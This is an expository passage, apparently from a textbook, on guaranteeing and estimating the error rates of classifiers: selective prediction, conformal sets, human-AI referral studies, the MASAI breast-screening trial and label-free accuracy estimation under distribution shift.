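The error rate on a sample of accepted cases is only an estimate. Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold, then checks 1,000 scans that pass it and finds two wrong labels. The observed error rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. The 95% upper bound is the rate $b$ at which two or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{1000}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{1000-j} = 0.05.$$

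The solution is about 0.63%. Over 20,000 accepted scans, that is the difference between 40 errors and 126.

This calculation is valid only if the hospital fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that threshold may have done well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for this. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee will fail. The algorithm sorts $m$ labelled cases by confidence and computes the upper bound at a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the maximum, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. It repeats this $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ times and gives each bound a failure probability of $\delta/k$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$.

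The search loosens the bound. With 5,000 labelled scans, $k$ is 13, and two errors in 1,000 accepted scans give an upper bound of about 0.96%, compared with 0.63% without the search.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on a CIFAR-10 network that mislabelled 6.5% of images when it never abstained. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta$ set to 0.1%.

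| Maximum error rate | Coverage on new images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% |

To get its error rate below 1%, the network had to abstain on 21% of the images, nearly three-quarters of which it had labelled correctly. On ImageNet, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate of 2% while answering on almost 60% of the images, under a lenient standard that counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

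The guarantee holds for any confidence score. With a poor score, the algorithm accepts fewer cases or fails to reach the target, but its bound remains valid. This is an advantage over calibration, which a developer can't guarantee. However, the bound covers only the average over accepted cases from the same source, and it counts a missed disease and a needless referral as one error each.

### Sets of answers

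Conformal prediction handles doubtful cases by giving a set of possible answers instead of withholding an answer. These sets contain the right answer at a stated rate. The split version works with an already trained network and needs only some labelled cases that the network hasn't seen.

Suppose the hospital's classifier chooses among four labels: healthy, diabetic eye disease, glaucoma and macular degeneration. The hospital wants sets that contain the right label 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is 10%. It has $n = 99$ labelled scans.

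1. **Score each labelled scan.** A common score is $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the true label $y$. A high score means that the network thought the truth unlikely.
2. **Find the cut-off.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, here $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
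3. **Build the set for a new scan.** Include every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

If the network gives a new scan 55% for diabetic eye disease, 25% for glaucoma, 12% for macular degeneration and 8% for healthy, the set contains the first two. If it gives one label 97%, the set contains only that one.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof that a set $C(x)$ built this way satisfies

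$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the new scan comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated and the network doesn't have to be accurate, although a bad network produces larger sets.

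The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scans is equally likely. This assumption is slightly weaker than independent draws from one population. Switching to a new camera after the 99th scan would violate exchangeability.

Statisticians also use the word "coverage" for the rate at which sets contain the truth, called set coverage here to distinguish it from the share of cases that a classifier accepts. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that larger sets should ideally signal greater uncertainty, so the hospital might accept scans whose sets have one label and refer the rest. But the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted scans alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 scans get a set with all four labels, which can't be wrong, and the other 600 get a single label. Set coverage of 90% allows 100 misses, which would all fall among those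 600, giving an error rate of 17%. A hospital that wants to act on single labels should put the guarantee on accepted cases, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

### Coverage for the average patient

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide poor performance in one group, as calibration did in the earlier example of two cameras. If set coverage is 95% for 80% of patients and 70% for the other 20%, the average is still 90%, but the set leaves out the true condition for 30% of patients in the smaller group.

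The 90% figure is also an average over the possible samples of labelled scans. With 99 labelled scans, set coverage at a particular hospital will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and with 1,000 it will typically be within about 1 point.

A doctor would prefer a guarantee that holds for the individual patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, the hospital has almost certainly never seen a scan identical to the new one. Using similar scans instead requires the assumption that they tend to have similar diagnoses. Without that assumption, a method has to allow for any diagnosis at this exact input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025)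 credits Vovk and colleagues with proving in 2005 that such a method must produce trivial sets, which are too broad to be useful.

One way to guarantee coverage for groups of patients is to raise the overall target. If the sets have 99.5% coverage overall, every group that makes up at least 5% of patients has at least 90% coverage, because even if all the misses fell in that group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. However, the sets would be much larger for everyone.

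Mondrian conformal prediction, described in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), instead finds a separate cut-off for each group. The hospital must name the groups in advance and have labelled cases from each. For 95% coverage, a group with fewer than 19 labelled cases gets sets that list every label. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalises this method by treating the single cut-off as a regression with only a constant term. Adding terms for camera or age lets the cut-off vary with them, and groups can overlap.

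### Restoring the guarantee after a shift

Several versions of conformal prediction can cope with a distribution shift, but each needs to know something about it.

| What changes | Remedy | What the hospital must know |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of images | Give more weight to labelled scans of the kinds that have become more common | How much more common each kind has become |
| The prevalence of disease | Use a separate cut-off for each label | That each condition looks the same as before |
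| Successive scans are no longer exchangeable | Accept a weaker guarantee | A limit on how far the data depart from the assumption |
| Anything, gradually | Adjust the cut-off after each hit or miss | The right diagnosis soon after each scan |
| The definition of disease | Start again with new labels | Diagnoses under the new definition |

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the weighted method in 2019. If the new camera took 20% of the labelled scans but takes 80% of the scans in use, each labelled scan from the new camera gets a weight of 4, and each one from the old camera gets 0.25. If none of the labelled scans came from the new camera, there are no scans from it to weight.

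With a separate cut-off for each condition, the sets include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients with glaucoma and at least 90% of healthy patients. Overall coverage therefore stays at 90% or more when the proportion of patients with glaucoma changes, even if the new proportion is unknown. This method needs enough labelled cases of every condition, including the rare ones.

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) covers data that aren't exchangeable, such as measurements that depend on earlier ones. It replaces the guarantee of $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a penalty for departing from exchangeability. If $\eta$ is 3 percentage points, a 90% guarantee becomes 87%. A hospital can't calculate $\eta$ from the images, so it needs some other reason to believe that the penalty is small.

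### What happens to a referred case

The guarantees cover the cases that the software keeps. If $H$ is the specialist's error rate on referred cases, the error rate of the whole arrangement is

$$\phi R + (1-\phi)H.$$

Suppose the software keeps 80% of the hospital's 20,000 scans a year, with an error rate of 1%, and specialists get 10% of the others wrong. The software then makes 160 errors a year and the specialists make 400. The 4,000 referred scans also take up specialists' time, and because they are harder than average, a specialist's usual error rate probably underestimates $H$.

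*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives some of the best evidence for dividing work by confidence. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from calibrated probabilities based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The paper measured $V(x)$, how often people were right when they saw the AI's probability $x$ that a statement was true. The AI alone would be right $\max(x, 1-x)$ of the time. If people who see "95%" are right only 90% of the time, for example, it is better to automate those cases.

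In Agarwal and colleagues' first experiment, people did worse than the AI when it was confident. They put less effort into those cases, but this had only a small effect on accuracy. The bigger problem was that they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies in a second experiment and found that the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted.

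In this experiment, the AI's probability was useful mainly for deciding who should handle a case. Showing it to people on the uncertain cases barely helped. When a person had to decide every case, seeing the probability did help, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

Fact-checking differs greatly from clinical work, and the experiment mainly measured accuracy, whereas in a hospital it matters which errors occur. The benefit of referral may also shrink as models improve. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy would still refer a substantial share of statements to people but be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

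Medical experiments suggest another reason to be careful about what the specialist sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so these figures show that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but don't measure how much harm it does in practice.

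People can also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. If the effect is real, a person who checks the software's confident "healthy" labels may catch fewer of its mistakes than their unaided performance suggests.

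The hospital could therefore try referring uncertain scans without showing the software's label, so that a wrong label can't sway the specialist. Withholding the software's suggestion had almost no downside in the fact-checking experiment, but this result may not carry over to retinal scans and would need to be tested there.

### Showing people a confidence score

Many hospitals will want a person to decide every case and will show the model's confidence score as advice. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants predicted other people's incomes. Participants trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that seeing the confidence score made their predictions more accurate.

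Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) got a better result on a similar task in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants, who had no special expertise, used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than \$80,000. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The team chose the eight errors so that the AI's confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four.

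| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without help. But the team recruited the group without help separately, so this comparison was not randomised. The group that saw confidence scores also did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 80%.

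A serious drawback is not visible in the averages. The next table shows the odds that participants followed the AI's advice, relative to the group that saw only its prediction, so a value of 2 means twice the odds.

| The AI's advice | Participants saw confidence | Participants saw accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 2.8 | 1.9 |

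Showing people confidence scores helped them accept right answers and reject wrong answers that had low scores, but it also made them much more likely to accept wrong answers that had high scores. The benefit therefore depends on what share of a system's errors have high scores. The researchers set that share at half.

Behzad and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, although accuracy on similar people looks a little safer in the last row. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by Wang and other members of the team, recommends this kind of information to designers of medical software and describes it as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't clearly support that, because in those cases participants who saw accuracy on similar people followed the wrong advice more often than participants who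 saw only the prediction.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), found the same pattern with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. When confidence matched the quality of the advice (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When confidence was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and people followed more of the wrong advice and rejected more of the right advice. The paper calls these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the experiment varied whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People, like thresholds, seem to benefit most when confidence ranks answers in this way.

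It is also unclear how people interpret a score. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, participants consistently asked for confidence indicators but interpreted them in contradictory ways, and several changed their interpretation during a single interview. In the study's experiment, trust fell more sharply after a wrong answer with high confidence than after a right answer with low confidence. A few confident mistakes could therefore lead staff to ignore a score that is usually informative.

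### The MASAI trial

The best clinical evidence for using a model's score to direct human work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could be used to select which mammograms need two readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help find suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That alone would cut readings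 by about 45%, and the trial measured a 44% reduction.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They report on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is the trial's closest approximation to a count of harmful misses.

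| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. The trial mainly tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI support was at most 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported method passed. This result does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the difference was only about 11 women. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

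Per 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

MASAI is strong evidence for using this software in this way, but the evidence comes from comparing outcomes in two randomly assigned groups of women. The trial tested the combined effect of the score, the software's markings, the radiologists and the rule for assigning readers. Its result did not depend on the risk score being calibrated, and it would have revealed a large, harmful drop in the radiologists' vigilance, which no statistic about the score could have shown.

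The score could not have replaced the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1% had a score of 10, so a hospital that dismissed every examination with a lower score unread would have missed about one in eight of them. Only 45.0% of interval cancers had a score of 10. In MASAI, a low score meant that one radiologist read the examination instead of two, so an error in the score was much less dangerous than it would be in a system that acted alone.

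Each way of combining AI with radiologists needs its own evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with another Swedish study, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study, in which AI assisted a single reader. Cancer detection rose by 29% in MASAI, 4% in the other Swedish study and 14% in the Korean study. The review calculates a combined figure but advises against using it, because the three studies addressed different questions.

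Even a software update can change what the score means. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed about the same, at 44.5%. A clinic that installed the update and kept MASAI's rule would send a different set of women to a second reader. The results might well be better, but MASAI tested the older version.

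## Estimating the error rate in a new setting

The MASAI trial counted missed cancers by following women for two years after screening. A hospital choosing a retinal classifier would like to know the error rate much sooner, ideally before a specialist has checked any of the labels. The hospital already has thousands of its own scans, and the classifier gives each one a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated at this hospital, their average equals the classifier's accuracy, and the hospital can calculate the error rate from the scores alone.

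Researchers have tested this idea by estimating a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence scores, then comparing that estimate with the accuracy calculated from the true labels.

### Three ways to read accuracy from scores

The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the mean confidence score on the new scans. The estimate can be correct even if the model is not fully calibrated, because overconfidence on some scans can cancel underconfidence on others. But a shift in the data often lowers accuracy more than confidence, and then the estimate is too optimistic.

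Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, instead used the change in confidence between old and new data:

$$\text{estimated new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} - (\text{old confidence} - \text{new confidence}).$$

Suppose the classifier had 94% accuracy and 97% mean confidence at the vendor's clinics, and its mean confidence at the hospital is 92%. Average confidence puts its accuracy at the hospital at 92%. The difference of confidences subtracts the 5-point drop in confidence from the original 94% accuracy, giving 89%, and so corrects for the 3 points of overconfidence already present at the clinics. A stronger version uses practice shifts to learn how many points of accuracy a model tends to lose for each point of confidence it loses.

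Guillory and colleagues tested this stronger version on 12 kinds of ImageNet model, using artificial distortions as the practice shifts. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Natural shifts | New kinds of distortion | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
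| Difference of confidences, with practice shifts | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

The confidence scores contain information about accuracy under shift, since using them cut the error in accuracy estimates on natural shifts from 23 points to 5. They helped little on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

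1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled scans from the vendor. Say it is 6%.
2. Find the score that 6% of those scans fall below. Say it is 71%.
3. Count the new scans with scores below 71%. If 15% of them are, the estimated error rate is 15%.

The number of scans below the threshold has to match the number the classifier gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same scans. A few extremely overconfident predictions also distort a count less than they distort an average.

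Garg and colleagues compared the three methods after temperature scaling. They used the version of the difference of confidences that needs no practice shifts, and a version of the threshold method with entropy as the score. The figures are again average errors in percentage points.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
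| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

The last row covers cases such as a model that learned the class "dog" from some breeds and is then applied to others. The equivalent at the eye hospital would be a form of the disease that was missing from the vendor's clinics.

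The direction of an estimate's error matters as well as its size. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that confidence-based methods often underestimate the error rate. On one collection of objects, thresholded confidence estimated an error rate of around 10% for some shifts where the true rate was close to 100%.

### Agreement between models

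A second model provides a partial check on the first. If two networks disagree about a scan, at least one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 12% means that their error rates average at least 6%. A common shortcut is to use the disagreement rate as the estimated error rate. The theory behind this shortcut requires the networks to be well calibrated as an ensemble, but a shift in the data tends to destroy that calibration.

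Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that doesn't depend on calibration. They took many networks and measured how often each pair agreed on old data and on new data. After a standard rescaling, the points for the pairs often lay close to a straight line. When they did, the accuracies of the individual networks lay close to almost the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can find the line from agreement and then use it to predict accuracy:

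$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and $a$ and $b$ come from the agreement line.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, the agreement line had $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. A network with 95% accuracy on the old photographs should therefore have 88.6% on the new ones. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%, so the estimate from agreement alone differs by 0.7 percentage points.

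On the eight shifts where the pattern held, a refined version of this method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points. On tissue slides from a different hospital, the pattern broke down and the average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence. A developer can detect the breakdown without labels, because the agreement points no longer form a line, but has no such check with the other methods. The match between the two lines is only an observed regularity of neural networks, and Baek and colleagues don't claim it is universal.

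Agreement between models does not reveal mistakes they share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, studied two families of frontier language models answering financial questions. In both families, some answers stayed the same under every variation of the question but were wrong.

### Using the expected share of each label

Lu and colleagues also use how common each condition is, which a hospital may know from its records. If 20% of patients have the disease and the classifier labels 40% of all patients "diseased", at least 20% of its labels must be wrong, however confident it is.

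Their method labels every scan so that each label's share of the scans matches its known share. Giving a scan the label $y$ carries a penalty of $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gave to $y$. The method finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, which is a standard optimal transport problem, and uses the average penalty as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the classifier labels four scans "diseased" and six "healthy", all at 90% confidence, but the known share of disease implies that two of the ten patients should be ill. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. The transport method has to switch two of the "diseased" scans to "healthy" to match the known share. Each switched scan adds 0.9 to the total and each of the other eight adds 0.1, so the estimate is (1.8 + 0.8)/10 = 26%.

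A version with a threshold did best overall in Lu and colleagues' tests. On the tissue slides, its estimates were off by 5.7 points on average, compared with 7.7 for thresholded confidence and 9.4 for average confidence. It did worse than average confidence on a set of online comments where the share of each label had changed. There it overestimated the error rate and was 4.7 points off, compared with 1.5 for average confidence. An eye hospital that extends screening to a district with more disease would have the same problem unless it knew the new prevalence.

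### The best recent method and a harder test

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model to check the classifier's predictions. Their method, FRAP, runs the new images through CLIP, a model trained on many kinds of captioned pictures. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's, then averages the two sets, giving more weight to the more confident model for each image. FRAP counts an image as a probable error if the classifier's probabilities fit this average poorly. It sets the cut-off using labelled old data, as thresholded confidence does.

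| Method | Average error over 18 test collections (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| FRAP | 6.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 |

A variant with a different foundation model and a fixed scale had an error of 5.7 points. FRAP's lead over optimal transport is small, and it gave the best estimate on only six of the 18 collections. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while the difference-of-confidences method was off by 2.0. When the team replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, still lower than for thresholded confidence. The image information in CLIP's output therefore explains only part of the improvement.

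Most of these collections contain everyday objects. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on a wider range of 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy on the new data. A negative value means the method tends to rank less accurate models above more accurate ones.

| Method | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | Tissue slides from another hospital | Chest X-rays |
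|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.88 | 0.17 | −0.51 | −0.75 |
| Agreement | 0.99 | 0.86 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 | −0.85 |

The methods worked best on artificial distortions, which earlier papers had used most, and did badly on the medical images. The chest X-ray test was deliberately hard. It used only ill women, a group on which the models did poorly, and because every patient was ill, the assumption of unchanged prevalence was badly wrong. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models were overconfident about such groups because they had learned misleading associations, for example between a patient's sex and the diagnosis.

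One method did rank the models well on both medical datasets. It measures the distance between a network's internal representations of its predicted labels. But on newly collected ImageNet photographs its correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.99 for thresholded confidence. A hospital without labeled data could not tell which of the two methods to trust.

### Two hospitals with the same scans

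A better method can't remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose two hospitals have identical sets of 10,000 scans, so the classifier gives the same labels and scores at both. It detects faint marks on 1,000 of the scans and labels them "healthy". The marks are harmless in 900 of those patients at hospital A, but at hospital B, where a different illness is common, they are an early sign of disease in 900.

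| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 1,000 scans with faint marks | 100 | 900 |
| Errors on the other 9,000 scans | 360 | 360 |
| Error rate | 4.6% | 12.6% |

A method that uses only the images, the scores and the vendor's labelled data has the same inputs at both hospitals, so it must return the same estimate. If it returns 4.6%, it is 8 percentage points too low at hospital B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 8.6%, is still 4 points off at both hospitals. Neither more unlabelled scans nor a better way of calculating the scores would help.

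This is a concept shift, like the one that Dutta and colleagues created by applying different definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift together determine the probability of each label for each image. Two common assumptions about the shift meet this condition.

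Under covariate shift, the chance of disease for a given image stays the same. The hospital can then give each of the vendor's labelled scans a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is large for kinds of scan that have become more common, and calculate the error rate on the weighted scans. As with weighted conformal prediction, this works only if every kind of scan at the hospital also occurs in the vendor's data.

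In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, the proportion of diseased eyes changes, but diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before. The weights then depend on the diagnosis instead of the image, and the hospital can estimate the new prevalence from how often the classifier gives each label. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops more precise estimates of this kind.

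The hospital has to know which assumption is right, because different assumptions can give different error estimates from the same data. Suppose 20% of the vendor's patients have the disease. Dark spots appear in 90% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones, and the classifier labels an eye "diseased" whenever it has spots, so its error rate at the vendor's clinics is 10%. At the new hospital, half of all scans show spots.

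| Assumption | What it implies at the new hospital | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 31% of patients with spots are healthy, and 3% of those without spots are ill, as before | 16.7% |
| Prevalence shift | Half the patients are ill, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy | 10.0% |

If the extra spots come from a dirty lens, neither assumption holds. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research in this area has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it addresses the case where the population and the quality of the data change together. The methods based on thresholds, agreement and foundation models also depend on assumptions, but these are harder to state in terms a hospital could check.

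### What a few labels are worth

A few labels are enough to distinguish the two hospitals. If each got confirmed diagnoses for ten of its patients with faint marks, hospital A would expect to find one ill patient and hospital B nine.

A small random sample also compares well with the label-free methods. The error rate in a sample of $n$ labelled cases typically misses the true rate by no more than about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. With 38 cases, that is 6.5 percentage points, the same as FRAP's average error. Thresholded confidence worked best on natural shifts of ImageNet, where its error was 0.8 points, and a random sample could need as many as 2,500 labels to match that. But the accuracy of a random sample follows from how it was drawn, whatever kind of shift has occurred. A label-free estimate may be excellent or 90 points off, and the hospital could not tell which from the estimate alone.

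Label-free estimates are still useful as an alarm because they take almost no effort and can run every day. If the estimate rises from 6% to 15% in a week, the hospital has good reason to check a sample of recent scans. A steady estimate is weaker evidence that the error rate is steady, since conditions at hospital A could become like those at hospital B without changing the estimate.

### The rule of three

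Safety claims usually concern rare failures, and a simple calculation shows how many trials they need. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

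$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, and it explains why supporting the earlier claim of fewer than 1 missed case in 200 required about 600 diseased eyes. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. With one failure it would need about 47,000 cases, and with two about 63,000.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of failure-free operation. One machine would take about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 75 years, and its software could not change during that time. No test programme can do this before a system goes into use, so a claim of such a low failure rate must also rest on other kinds of evidence.

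The trials also have to be independent. Scans of both eyes of 15,000 patients give less information about the error rate than scans of one eye each from 30,000 patients, because whatever misleads the classifier in one eye is often present in the other.

The mix of cases must match the intended use too. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) measure the probability of misclassification per random input, where inputs follow the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. In the earlier example of two cameras, testing equal numbers of scans from each would give an error rate of 17.5% instead of 10%. Dong and colleagues also include evidence on how often small changes to an input alter the label, which ordinary testing on separate cases leaves out.

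### Bounds from test data and training data

When a test does find errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. For a fixed model and $m$ independent test cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{3/20{,}000}$, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the hospital observes an error rate of 2%, it can claim that the true rate is at most 3.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

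Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so its upper limit is higher than necessary when errors are rare. An exact calculation for 200 errors in 10,000 cases gives an upper limit of just under 2.3%. With no errors in 10,000 cases, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%.

The bound applies only to a model that the developer fixed before looking at the test cases. A network's training data can't serve as its test data, since training selects weights that do well on exactly those cases. A bound that allows for this selection has to hold at once for every model that training could have produced. If there are $M$ of them, the margin becomes

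$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 10,000 training images, the formula gives an upper limit of about 3,300% on its error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Getting the margin back to 1.2 points would take about 74 billion images. Under the same formula, reusing a test set widens the margin much less. A developer who compares 100 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and picks the best has a margin of 1.9 points instead of 1.2.

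More refined bounds treat some settings of the weights as more likely than others. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds consider a distribution over networks and give a smaller margin when training keeps that distribution close to one chosen in advance. Researchers have used such methods to get error limits below 100% even for ImageNet networks, but Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, consider the results too loose to predict much about a model's behaviour in practice.

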